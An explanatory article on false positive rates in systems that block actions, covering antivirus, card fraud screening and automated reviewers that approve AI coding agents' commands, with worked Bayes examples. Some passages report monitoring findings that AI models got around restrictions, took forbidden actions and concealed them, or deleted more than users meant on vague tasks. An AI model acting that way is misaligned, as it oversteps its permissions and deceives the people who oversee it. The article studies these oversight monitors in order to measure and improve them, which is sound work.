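# False positive rates in security systems that block actions

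## What do false positive rate and detection rate mean when a system blocks actions?

A blocking system is software that decides whether to allow or block an action before the action takes effect. The action may be a program starting on a laptop, a card payment to a merchant, or a command that an AI model issues on someone's computer. A false positive, or wrong block, is a harmless action that the system blocks, and a false negative, or miss, is a harmful action that it allows. Testers summarise the system's performance with the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and the detection rate, which is the share of harmful actions it blocks.

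Endpoint security, a familiar example, is software on laptops and servers that detects and often blocks malicious programs and behaviour. *Endpoint Protection Platform*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, lists antivirus programs and personal firewalls as examples. Some of this software reacts to what a program does. One Microsoft rule for Windows stops Office applications from launching other programs, because attackers often use malware that does this. Legitimate software sometimes does it too, and the rule then blocks it wrongly.

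Payment fraud screening does a similar job for card transactions in real time. *ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the fraud detection company Feedzai, describes the usual design. A machine learning model gives each transaction a score between 0 and 1, typically the estimated probability of fraud. Hand-written rules then use the score and other details, such as the amount, to accept the transaction, decline it, or send it to a human analyst.

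The newest case is the reviewer that checks an AI agent's commands. An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two agents that write software, traditionally asked the user before doing anything risky. Both companies now offer a mode in which a second AI model decides whether to allow the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such reviewer, which checks most shell commands and web requests before they run. The agent can read files, and edit files inside the project, without review.

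### Alerting, holding and blocking

A system that flags an action can alert someone, wait for someone to approve the action, or stop it. Microsoft's security rules for Windows have three modes that roughly match these options. In Audit mode, a rule only logs what it would have blocked. In Warn mode, it blocks the action, but the user can click Unblock to allow it for 24 hours. In Block mode, it blocks the action without giving the user that option.

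An alert does not stop the action that triggered it. A false alert takes some of an analyst's time, and the person who took the action may never hear about it. However, correct alerts can arrive after the program has already run or the money has been transferred.

A hold suspends an action until a person has ruled on it, so a false positive takes up the reviewer's time and delays the person waiting. British law has allowed holds on certain payments since 30 October 2024. According to *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*, a summary by the law firm CMS, a provider may delay these payments by up to a further 72 hours if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by a third party. Another law firm, TLT, notes that the provider is then liable for any charges and interest the delay causes the customer, whether or not the payment eventually goes out.

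When a coding agent's action is held for approval, the person who waits and the person who decides are usually the same user. The hold stops a dangerous action only if that user notices the danger, and they may not be reading very carefully. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. It also describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which a plainly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt partway through each coding session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic makes the reviewer, and the testers worked in a test environment, so the gap could well be narrower among users working on their own projects.

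A block stops the action without consulting anyone. A wrong block harms whoever needed the action, such as an office worker whose accounting program won't start, a shopper whose card is declined, or a merchant who loses the sale. For AI agents, the harm can be small. When Claude Code's reviewer refuses a command, the agent receives a reason and usually finds another route, so according to Anthropic a wrong block leads to a single retry. OpenAI's documentation for Codex describes a similar process, in which the agent must find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user.

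A miss has the same consequences whichever response the system uses, because the system never flagged the action. A bank that screens payments bears only part of the losses from the fraud it misses. According to the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*, merchants absorbed 49.9% of 2023 fraud losses across the US debit card issuers that the rule covers, the issuers absorbed 28.3%, and cardholders bore the rest.

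Published figures do not always distinguish between these responses. NIST's *False Positive* lists several definitions of the term, including an alert about a vulnerability that isn't there and the classification of benign activity as malicious. Neither of these requires the tool to stop anything. The meaning of "alert" also varies. *FAA Framework* (2025), a paper on automating card fraud investigations, uses it for a case that an analyst should investigate. Aparício and colleagues use it for a held transaction, on which an analyst must make the final decision. They also count a legitimate payment as a false positive whether the system declined it or only sent it for review, so a false positive rate under their definition can be higher than the rate of wrong blocks.

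### A worked example with 100,000 actions

Suppose a system examines 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. It blocks 90 of the harmful ones and 500 of the harmless ones. These are made-up numbers, though the rates they produce are not far from what Anthropic reports for Claude Code. Statisticians lay such results out in a two-by-two table called a confusion matrix:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
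|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 90 | 500 | 590 |
| Allowed | 10 | 99,400 | 99,410 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

All the usual rates come from dividing one number in this table by another.

| Rate | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all examined actions that are harmful | 100 ÷ 100,000 | 0.1% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of harmless actions that the system blocks | 500 ÷ 99,900 | 0.50% |
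| Detection rate, also recall or true positive rate | Share of harmful actions that the system blocks | 90 ÷ 100 | 90% |
| Miss rate, also false negative rate | Share of harmful actions that the system lets through | 10 ÷ 100 | 10% |
| Precision | Share of blocks that stopped something harmful | 90 ÷ 590 | 15.3% |

The detection rate is the share of harmful actions that the system blocks, and the miss rate is the share it allows, so the two always add up to 100%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the system blocks, so the other two rates don't determine it. Precision is the share of blocked actions that were harmful. Since blocked actions can be harmful or harmless, precision depends on how many harmful actions there were to begin with.

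To fill in the table, somebody must first sort the actions into harmful and harmless. In payments, the sorting relies on analysts' decisions and on chargebacks, the reimbursements that cardholders claim after a disputed transaction. Sorting an AI agent's actions is harder because the same command can be harmful or harmless depending on what the user asked for. In one of the incidents that prompted Anthropic's reviewer, a user told the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code repository, and the agent began deleting the copies on the remote server. If the user had named those copies, the same command would have been harmless. The reviewer in Codex also approves some nominally risky actions when the user has explicitly requested them, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*.

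### What the rates are often mistaken for

An FPR of 0.50% means that the system blocks one in 200 harmless actions. In the example, however, 500 of the 590 blocks are mistakes, or 84.7%. The FPR divides the wrong blocks by all 99,900 harmless actions, while the share of blocks that are wrong divides them by the 590 blocks. The second figure is so much larger because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. A help desk or fraud team that receives the blocks will find that 84.7% of them are mistakes, while someone using the computer will have closer to 0.50% of their actions wrongly blocked.

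Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, is even less informative. The system in the example gets 90 harmful and 99,400 harmless actions right, so its accuracy is 99.49%. Switching it off would let every harmful action through but raise its accuracy to 99.9%. Google's machine learning course gives a similar example, in which 1% of cases are positive and a model that always predicts "negative" is 99% accurate "despite being useless".

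The share of requests refused looks a lot like an FPR, and companies find it much easier to collect because they only have to count refusals, not judge which were right. In the example, the system refuses 590 of 100,000 actions, or 0.59%, which is close to the FPR because nearly all the actions are harmless. Suppose instead that 10,000 of the 100,000 actions are harmful, as might happen during an attack, and the system itself is unchanged. It then blocks 9,000 harmful actions and about 450 harmless ones, so the share refused rises to about 9.5% even though the FPR is still 0.50%.

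Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the agent can touch. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven, or roughly 1% of the actions it reviewed and 0.07% of everything the agent did. The FPR on reviewed actions could therefore be anywhere from zero, if all seven denials were right, to about 1%, if all seven were mistakes. In the team's usability test, the reviewer accepted 99.1% of requests that users had approved. This is closer to measuring an FPR, but only to the extent that a user's approval shows a command to be harmless, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous one.

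The share of sessions with a denial also doesn't show how many denials were correct. At Gusto, a customer of Anthropic, about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one denial. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the reviewer is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but false positives alone could produce the same figure. A reviewer with an FPR of 0.4% that checked 26 commands per session, all harmless, would block at least one in about 10% of sessions if its errors were independent.

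### Thresholds and operating points

Many blocking systems score how suspicious an action looks and block it if the score is above a threshold. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter treats both as spam, and at 0.95 it catches only the first. Raising the threshold tends to produce fewer wrong blocks but more misses. Google calls 0.5 a poor choice when one kind of error costs more than the other or when one class is rare, and both are usually true in security. A threshold can also be written in words instead of numbers. The British rule on delayed payments requires "reasonable grounds", which the regulator takes to mean more than mere speculation, according to TLT.

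Each threshold produces an FPR and a detection rate, which together are the system's operating point. In the example, the operating point is an FPR of 0.50% and a detection rate of 90%. Plotting the operating points for every threshold gives the ROC curve. Judging a system requires both rates, because a system can reach a detection rate of 100% by blocking everything or an FPR of zero by blocking nothing.

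Claude Code's reviewer shows how much the false positive rate and detection rate can vary even when the same AI model does the judging. It works in two stages, which differ in their final instruction. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. On its own, it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and caught 93.4% of the dangerous ones that Anthropic had collected from real sessions. The second stage reviews only the actions the first has flagged and reasons at more length before deciding. With both stages running, the false positive rate fell to 0.4% and the detection rate to 83%. The detection figures are less reliable than the false positive figures because they are based on only 52 dangerous actions, so one action more or less changes the detection rate by nearly two percentage points. The false positive figures are based on 10,000 tool calls by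 Anthropic's employees.

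## Why can a small false positive rate still make most blocks wrong?

Claude Code's reviewer wrongly blocks about one harmless action in 250. Users can't work out from that rate alone what share of its blocks are mistakes, because that also depends on the base rate, the proportion of attempted actions that are harmful. If an agent never attempted anything harmful, every block would be a mistake, however low the false positive rate.

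### The break-even false positive rate

Bayes' theorem, a basic result in probability, gives the exact relationship. The chance that an action is harmful and the system blocks it is the base rate times the detection rate. The chance that an action is harmless and the system blocks it anyway is the FPR times one minus the base rate. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives the precision:

Precision = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ (detection rate × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate))

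For the earlier example of 100,000 actions (base rate 0.1%, detection rate 90%, FPR 0.50%), the formula gives 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.004995) = 15.3%, the same as before.

For at least half the blocks to be right, the harmless blocks must not outnumber the harmful ones. Rearranging the formula gives the highest FPR that allows this:

FPR ≤ detection rate × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)

In the example, the FPR has to be below 0.09% for most blocks to be right, and the system's actual FPR is more than five times that. If nine in ten blocks had to be right, the limit would drop to 0.01%. When harmful actions are rare, one minus the base rate is almost exactly 1, so as a rule of thumb, most blocks are right only if the FPR is lower than the base rate.

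Improving the detection rate barely raises precision. If the system in the example caught all 100 harmful actions instead of 90, its precision would rise only from 15.3% to 16.7%. Halving the wrong blocks from 500 to 250 instead would raise it to 26.5%.

### Axelsson's argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) contains the best-known version of this argument in computer security. Axelsson published an expanded version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, in 2000. An intrusion detection system searches logs or network traffic for signs of an attack and raises an alarm when it finds them. The arithmetic is the same for alarms as for blocks.

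Axelsson starts with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The disease affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive far outnumber sick people. Most people guess a much higher figure because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy.

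Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Each day, its machines write about 1,000,000 audit records, which are log entries of what users and programs do. He assumes two attempted intrusions a day and estimates, from his earlier study of attacks on SunOS machines, that each leaves traces in ten records. So 20 of the 1,000,000 records belong to an attack, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

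Suppose the detector catches every attack and has an FPR of 1 in 100,000. Precision is then 0.00002 ÷ (0.00002 + 0.00001), or about 66%. Precision falls to 58% with a more realistic detection rate of 70%, and to about 2% with perfect detection but an FPR of 1 in 1,000.

Counting alarms gives the same results. Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events of ten records each. At an FPR of 1 in 100,000, the security officer gets one false alarm and two real ones a day. At 1 in 1,000, the officer gets 100 false alarms and the same two real ones. One person could perhaps still investigate 102 alarms a day, but Axelsson expects that nobody would care when the alarm went off.

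Events that raise no alarm, on the other hand, are nearly always harmless. With 70% detection and an FPR of 1 in 100,000, more than 99.999% of them are, but that is only slightly higher than the 99.998% of all events that are harmless.

Axelsson also compared his target with published test results. Several detectors had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. In his scenario, between one in ten and one in 1,000 of their alarms would be real. A few detectors came close to the target, including the best system in an evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency. But that evaluation used simulated traffic, and Axelsson suspected that its harmless traffic varied too little to cause many false alarms.

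### Testing the assumptions

The formula is certain, but its result depends heavily on the base rate, which is a guess. Axelsson calls his probabilities subjective and notes that figures on real attempted intrusions are hard to get. If the installation had one intrusion every five days instead of two a day, a detector that caught every intrusion and had an FPR of 1 in 100,000 would have a precision of 17%, not 66%.

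Attackers can also raise the base rate. An automated attack that tries thousands of passwords could easily produce 200 harmful events a day, or 0.2% of the total, which would raise the precision of the detector with an FPR of 1 in 1,000 from 2% to 67%. A 0.2% share is far below the level of about 30% that Axelsson thought intrusions would have to reach before they affected his calculation. The improvement would be somewhat misleading, though, because most of the correct alarms would concern the noisy password attack, and a quieter intruder's alarm would still be among 100 false ones.

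The required FPR also depends on what counts as one case. Suppose Axelsson's detector judged whole login sessions instead of events, and the installation had 1,000 sessions a day, two of them hostile. One false alarm a day would then be an FPR of about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times higher than before, even though the officer would receive the same alarms. Axelsson avoids this problem by recommending that false alarms be compared with the number of intrusions you expect to detect, rather than the number of false alarms that could have occurred.

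*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) shows how many false alarms a low false positive rate can produce when a detector judges each packet, the small unit in which data travels. The paper uses a 2011 traffic volume of 2.5 terabytes a day, which is about 120 million packets an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of them raises about 442,700 false alarms an hour. If an analyst can handle 12 alarms an hour, the network needs nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift.

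Erbacher's calculation probably overstates the problem. One ordinary download can consist of thousands of packets, and software could merge the alarms they trigger. Erbacher says counting by sessions is less problematic. The 0.37% is also uncertain. The paper it comes from gives different values for its "false alarm rate" and its "false positive rate", and Erbacher had to assume what the figure meant. He also cites a survey by the security company FireEye in which 37% of executives at large companies reported more than 10,000 alerts a month, or about 14 an hour, of which 52% were false. The tools in those companies evidently produced far fewer alerts than his calculation implies, and nearly half were correct.

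Erbacher's stronger criticism is that researchers often test detectors on data with far more attacks than a real network would see. He mentions one collection in which 40% of the items are attacks. On that collection, the system in the example of 100,000 actions would have a precision of 99% instead of 15%.

He also found researchers using "false alarm rate" for several different quantities. In the example of 100,000 actions, these are the FPR (0.50%), the share of blocks that are wrong (84.7%), the miss rate (10%), the average of the FPR and the miss rate (5.25%) and their sum (10.5%). A reader who confuses two of them can be off by a factor of more than 100.

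Axelsson's conclusion also assumes that a security officer won't tolerate alarms that are wrong half the time. The 1999 version states this as his belief. In 2000 he supported it with studies of operators in power stations, paper mills, steel mills and large ships, which suggested that most would have lost faith in an alarm well before that point. He found no such experiments in intrusion detection. The findings may also not apply to blocking systems, since a coding agent can respond to a wrong block by trying something else, without anyone investigating it. A precision of 50% is therefore a convenient reference point, and whether a lower one is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error causes.

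### How often do AI agents attempt something harmful?

Claude Code's reviewer has an FPR of 0.4% and a detection rate of 83%, so half of its blocks are wrong when about one reviewed action in 210 is harmful. The table shows the expected results for 100,000 reviewed actions at three possible base rates, assuming the FPR and detection rate stay the same.

| Harmful share of reviewed actions | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Precision |
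|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 2% |

Nobody appears to know which row is closest to the truth. The 52 dangerous actions that Anthropic collected came from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards. They can't be used to calculate a rate without the total number of actions in all sessions.

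OpenAI's snapshot of Codex includes the total number of actions. If the reviewer made no mistakes, the base rate was about 1% among the reviewed actions but 0.07% among all actions, most of which stayed inside the sandbox. A reviewer that sees only the riskier actions faces a higher base rate and can have higher precision at the same FPR. But some denials may have been mistakes, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few of the rarer dangerous situations.

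Monitoring of one recent model suggests lower figures. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got around a restriction in less than 0.01% of its responses. A companion page, *Section 4a*, reports that earlier versions took forbidden actions and then tried to conceal them in less than 0.001% of interactions. The share of all harmful actions is presumably higher, because these are narrow kinds of misbehaviour and the monitoring may have missed some cases. The bottom row of the table is still plausible for a well-behaved agent.

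Deliberately difficult tests produce much higher rates. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of agent software and AI model on 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old code branches or restarting a service. Each instruction had 32 versions, from fully specified to very vague, and the agents could act without asking for approval. Depending on the combination, the agents changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 27% to 46% of all runs, and in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted at all.

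We can't infer much about ordinary use from these rates, because each run is a whole task rather than a single action, and the researchers describe the benchmark as a stress test that doesn't predict how often incidents occur. But the results show that the base rate depends strongly on what users write. Agents that acted hit a wrong target in 9.6% of runs when the instruction named its target exactly, and in 75.1% when it used a phrase like "the old one" that could fit several things. A reviewer's blocks could therefore be mostly right for a team that gives vague instructions and mostly wrong for one that gives exact instructions.

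Anthropic's August 2026 announcement reports on sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A grading model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. These percentages are almost certainly much higher than they would be across all sessions, because the flagged sessions already looked suspicious.

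The base rate of harmful actions also changes as models improve. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview in one of Anthropic's tests of destructive behaviour. If harmful actions became similarly rarer in real use, a larger share of an unchanged reviewer's blocks would be wrong, even though users would be safer.

### How wrong blocks add up over a long task

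Precision matters to whoever investigates the blocks. Someone who leaves an agent to work for hours will care more about whether a wrong block is likely to interrupt it. If the reviewer's errors are independent, each harmless action gets through with a probability of 1 − FPR, and n harmless actions all get through with a probability of (1 − FPR)^n. The chance of at least one wrong block is therefore:

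1 − (1 − FPR)^n

At the 0.4% of Claude Code's reviewer, this comes to 33% for 100 actions and 87% for 500.

| Harmless actions reviewed | FPR 0.4% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 10% | 1% |
| 500 | 87% | 39% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 63% | 10% |

The formula doesn't include the base rate, so wrong blocks build up even if the agent never attempts anything harmful. But only reviewed actions count. If 7.2% of actions reach the reviewer, as in OpenAI's snapshot, a task of 500 actions involves 36 reviews, and at an FPR of 0.4% the chance of at least one wrong block is 13%.

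At a given FPR, a longer task is more likely to have at least one action wrongly blocked. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code was working alone for longer in its longest sessions. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls*, that time rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. If the number of reviewed actions doubled from 100 to 200 as a result, the chance of at least one wrong block at a 0.4% FPR would rise from 33% to 55%.

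False positives probably cluster. By default, Claude Code's reviewer trusts only the repository the user is working in, so a company that hasn't listed its internal servers as trusted may see the same kind of harmless command blocked repeatedly. An agent may also respond to a wrong block with a similar command that the reviewer rejects for the same reason.

Clustering concentrates wrong blocks in fewer sessions without changing their average number, which is still two per 500 harmless actions at an FPR of 0.4%. Suppose the overall FPR stays at 0.4%, but after each wrong block, the next action has a 50% chance of being wrongly blocked too. The chance of at least one wrong block in 500 actions then falls from 87% to about 63%.

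The sessions that do have wrong blocks fare worse, partly because both companies' products stop an agent after repeated denials. Claude Code hands control back to the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the process if no user is present. OpenAI says Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, about one 500-action session in 31,000 would have three wrong blocks in a row. With the clustering just described, more than one in five would.

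## What does a wrong block cost, and how do people respond to it?

The harm from a wrong block depends mainly on what the system blocked and how easily someone can undo it. A coding agent that can't run one command can usually try another, but an antivirus program that removes a file Windows needs may leave an office with no working computers. False positives also do harm indirectly, because people who see many of them tend to stop reading the warnings or switch the protection off, which can let real attacks through.

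### The McAfee update of April 2010

Antivirus programs need frequent updates to recognize new malware. On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee sent its corporate customers an update that caused its program to flag a normal Windows file as a virus. The file, svchost.exe, runs many of Windows' background services. The error occurred on machines running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, according to *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a notice from US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team. Microsoft (2010) warned that once McAfee's program quarantined the file, the computer would keep restarting.

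The affected computers also lost their network connection, which made the mistake much harder to reverse. Many companies used central management software to send McAfee's updates to all their machines, and this seems to have helped the bad update spread. *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* (Bruneau, 2010) points out that the same software couldn't withdraw the update because the machines were offline. McAfee published a corrected update later that day and a repair tool early the next day, but technicians still had to go from computer to computer.

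CBS News' *Anti-Virus Program Causes PC Reboot Mayhem* reports that about a third of Rhode Island's hospitals stopped treating emergency patients without traumatic injuries and postponed some elective surgery. Kentucky's state police had to shut down the computers in their patrol cars. *Software update shuts down thousands of University of Michigan Health System* (Reed, 2010) reports that nearly a third of the computers in the university's health system and medical school went down.

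The repairs alone must have been expensive. InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup* cites the head of a forensics company, who said that one large US multinational had 50,000 PCs stuck in the restart loop. If a technician needed 15 minutes for each PC, those repairs would have taken 12,500 hours. McAfee estimated that the update had affected less than 0.5% of its business accounts, but a single account may cover tens of thousands of computers.

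McAfee first said the update had passed its quality testing. A day later, in AFP's *McAfee* (2010), an executive blamed a recent change to the test environment and promised extra checks on updates that affect critical system files. The update targeted malware that attacks essential Windows files, according to a company statement in eWeek, and a rule against such malware has to examine the files whose removal does the most damage.

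The false positive rate doesn't capture this kind of damage. Someone counting wrongly flagged files would have recorded one mistake, the same as for a program that hardly anyone uses. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 also stopped Windows machines from starting, but the cause was a faulty update that crashed Windows, not a harmless file mistaken for malware.

### The cost of interrupting someone

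With coding agents, asking the user for approval can be worse than wrongly blocking an action. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, the automated reviewer denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without the reviewer, Codex would have asked the user about all 720 actions that needed approval.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured how long such decisions take. Participants who approved or refused every action of a simulated assistant spent about 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. At that speed, 720 decisions would take about 96 minutes. The total delay could be much longer, because an agent that asks a question while the user is away has to wait until they return.

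Anthropic says that Claude Code users at companies that adopted the automated reviewer ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). The reviewer may not be the only reason, because developers who already delegate a lot of work to agents have the most to gain from fewer prompts and so may also be the most likely to turn the reviewer on.

### How security analysts deal with false alarms

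In 2013, attackers broke into the network of the US retailer Target and installed malware to steal customers' card data. A detection tool that Target had bought months earlier for $1.6 million flagged the malware. Target's security team in Bangalore passed the alert to the team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that feature off.

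Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, retell the Target case and say that switching off automatic responses isn't unusual. Security teams see so many false alarms that they don't trust the tools to act on their own. Target therefore had a system that could block but only sent alerts, and its staff may have been sceptical of the alerts too.

The researchers surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that investigate an organisation's alarms, and interviewed 21 people from seven centres, five of them in the UK. Fourteen survey respondents agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and two disagreed. Five agreed that the tools often miss attacks, and six disagreed. Eighteen said that people must help detect attacks because automated systems can't do it alone.

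The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that were false at a single centre. One survey respondent reported finding a real threat in 1 of every 100 alerts, and another in 50 of every 200.

Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% consists mostly of what one interviewee called benign triggers, where the tool correctly found what it was looking for but the organisation had a legitimate reason for it. For example, one centre received many alarms about outdated versions of Java because many of its customers knowingly ran them. Interviewees distinguished benign triggers from false alarms, where nothing relevant to security had happened, and Alahmadi and colleagues want vendors and researchers to count the two separately.

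Knowing whether a rule misfired or worked as written helps whoever has to fix it, but makes little difference to the person whose program won't start. If a rule blocked every program that used an old version of Java, companies that depended on such a program would lose it even though the rule had worked as written.

Some rules that cause false alarms are too useful to remove. One interviewee had a customer who sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. Every sale set off an alarm, because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data. The team couldn't turn the rule off, presumably because they would then miss real attacks. Analysts at firms that monitor other companies' networks also said they passed doubtful alarms to the customer to be safe, which leaves the false positives to someone who knows less about them.

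Another interviewee said he didn't have much respect for alarms that came without a usable explanation. The study supports the idea that false alarms gradually reduce trust, but it can't show how many attacks analysts miss as a result. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, mostly in the security industry, and relied on what interviewees said about their work.

By contrast, the people interviewed for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) didn't consider false positives a significant problem, according to Alahmadi and colleagues. The disagreement may partly be about definitions, since an analyst who counts benign triggers as correct alarms will report far fewer false positives.

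In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one security operations centre (SOC) real alarms from their own workplace and asked whether each pointed to a real problem. They were right in 83% of cases, though they could rarely give a correct justification. So analysts can often recognise a false alarm when a researcher asks them to look at it, but the experiment didn't measure how carefully they look at an alarm on an ordinary day after handling many others.

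### Workarounds by users of coding agents

Claude Code's permission prompts resemble an alarm system with very low precision. In its account of how the reviewer works, Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of prompts. In August 2026, it reported 97%. At the later rate, only 3% of prompts would concern something that needed stopping, if users' decisions were all correct.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 999 of every 1,000 commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user approves 99.9% of them. Anthropic makes a better argument for inattention by comparing permission prompts with the plans that Claude Code sometimes presents before it starts work. Users reject 3% of the prompts but 39% of the plans, so they evidently read some of what the agent shows them. But people can reject a plan because they'd prefer a different design, so the gap isn't purely a difference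 in attention.

Many users avoid the prompts by writing rules that let some shell commands run without approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule. A rule can be quite safe if it only covers, say, a code formatter. However, Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can delete files or start other programs. It isn't clear whether the last two figures are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule.

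Another 25% of interactive sessions start with all permission checks bypassed. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted the automated reviewer because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks.

Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI staff frustrated by approval prompts switch to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox, and that a sizable minority of users let Codex run any command beginning with "python" without approval. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts a second Codex agent with its checks turned off. Other users keep the prompts but approve commands they don't fully understand.

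These workarounds reduce the detection rate in practice. Suppose a check catches 90% of harmful commands, but users bypass it in a quarter of sessions. If harmful commands are equally common in all sessions, the check catches 67.5% of them overall. A stricter check that catches 95% but leads users to bypass it in 40% of sessions would catch 57% overall.

Skipping the prompts isn't always reckless. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 82% said they were more likely to grant permission when the agent was working in a controlled or isolated environment, where a mistake can do less damage. Some of the Claude Code sessions that bypass checks may well run in such environments.

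The same survey suggests that many people's attention does decline. A third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully. One interviewee stopped caring because the agent kept asking for similar permissions, and another approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Few people like to admit to carelessness, so the true share of careless users is probably higher.

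About 77% of respondents also said they check a request more carefully if it would write or delete something or give the agent greater privileges. If they really do, skimming routine requests would matter less, because they would still notice the dangerous ones.

### Do people notice the dangerous command?

Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers mostly didn't, refusing 13.6% of the planted commands against the automated reviewer's 89%. Anthropic also compared the decisions command by command, which is enough to fill in a complete table:

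| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the system had stopped every command that either the tester or the reviewer rejected, it would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than with the reviewer alone. The testers caught just 5% of the commands that the reviewer missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

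Testers who saw the dangerous command early in the session refused it about 17% of the time. After 50 or more prompts, they refused it about 5% of the time, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same. Fatigue from repeated prompts may explain the drop, but it can't be the main reason testers missed the command, because even fresh testers missed it about five times in six. Some testers may not have understood the command, and others may not have cared what happened in a test environment where they had nothing to lose. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the evaluation was about permission prompts.

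Anthropic didn't publish a false positive rate for either the testers or Claude Code's reviewer, which is the larger gap in the results. The reviewer's 0.4% comes from a separate, earlier test, and we don't know how many harmless commands the testers refused. If that number fell along with their detection rate during the session, they were approving more commands of every kind.

Yan's experiment measured how often people blocked necessary actions and how often they allowed unrequested ones. The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the task, and the other seven went beyond it, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and about 6%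 of the necessary ones.

Several differences could explain why Yan's participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan described each action in plain language, and participants had answered questions about similar actions beforehand. They also made only 18 decisions, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among dozens of prompts, which is closer to real use, where harmful actions are rare.

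However, wrongly refusing 6% of harmless actions would be a serious problem in real use. Someone with that rate makes about 15 times as many wrong blocks as a reviewer with an FPR of 0.4%, although the comparison is rough because booking an airport ride is a very different decision from running a shell command.

Yan also found that fewer prompts didn't make people more careful. In a second group, an AI model approved eight of the necessary actions automatically and left the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. These participants blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, a slightly smaller share than participants who decided on every action.

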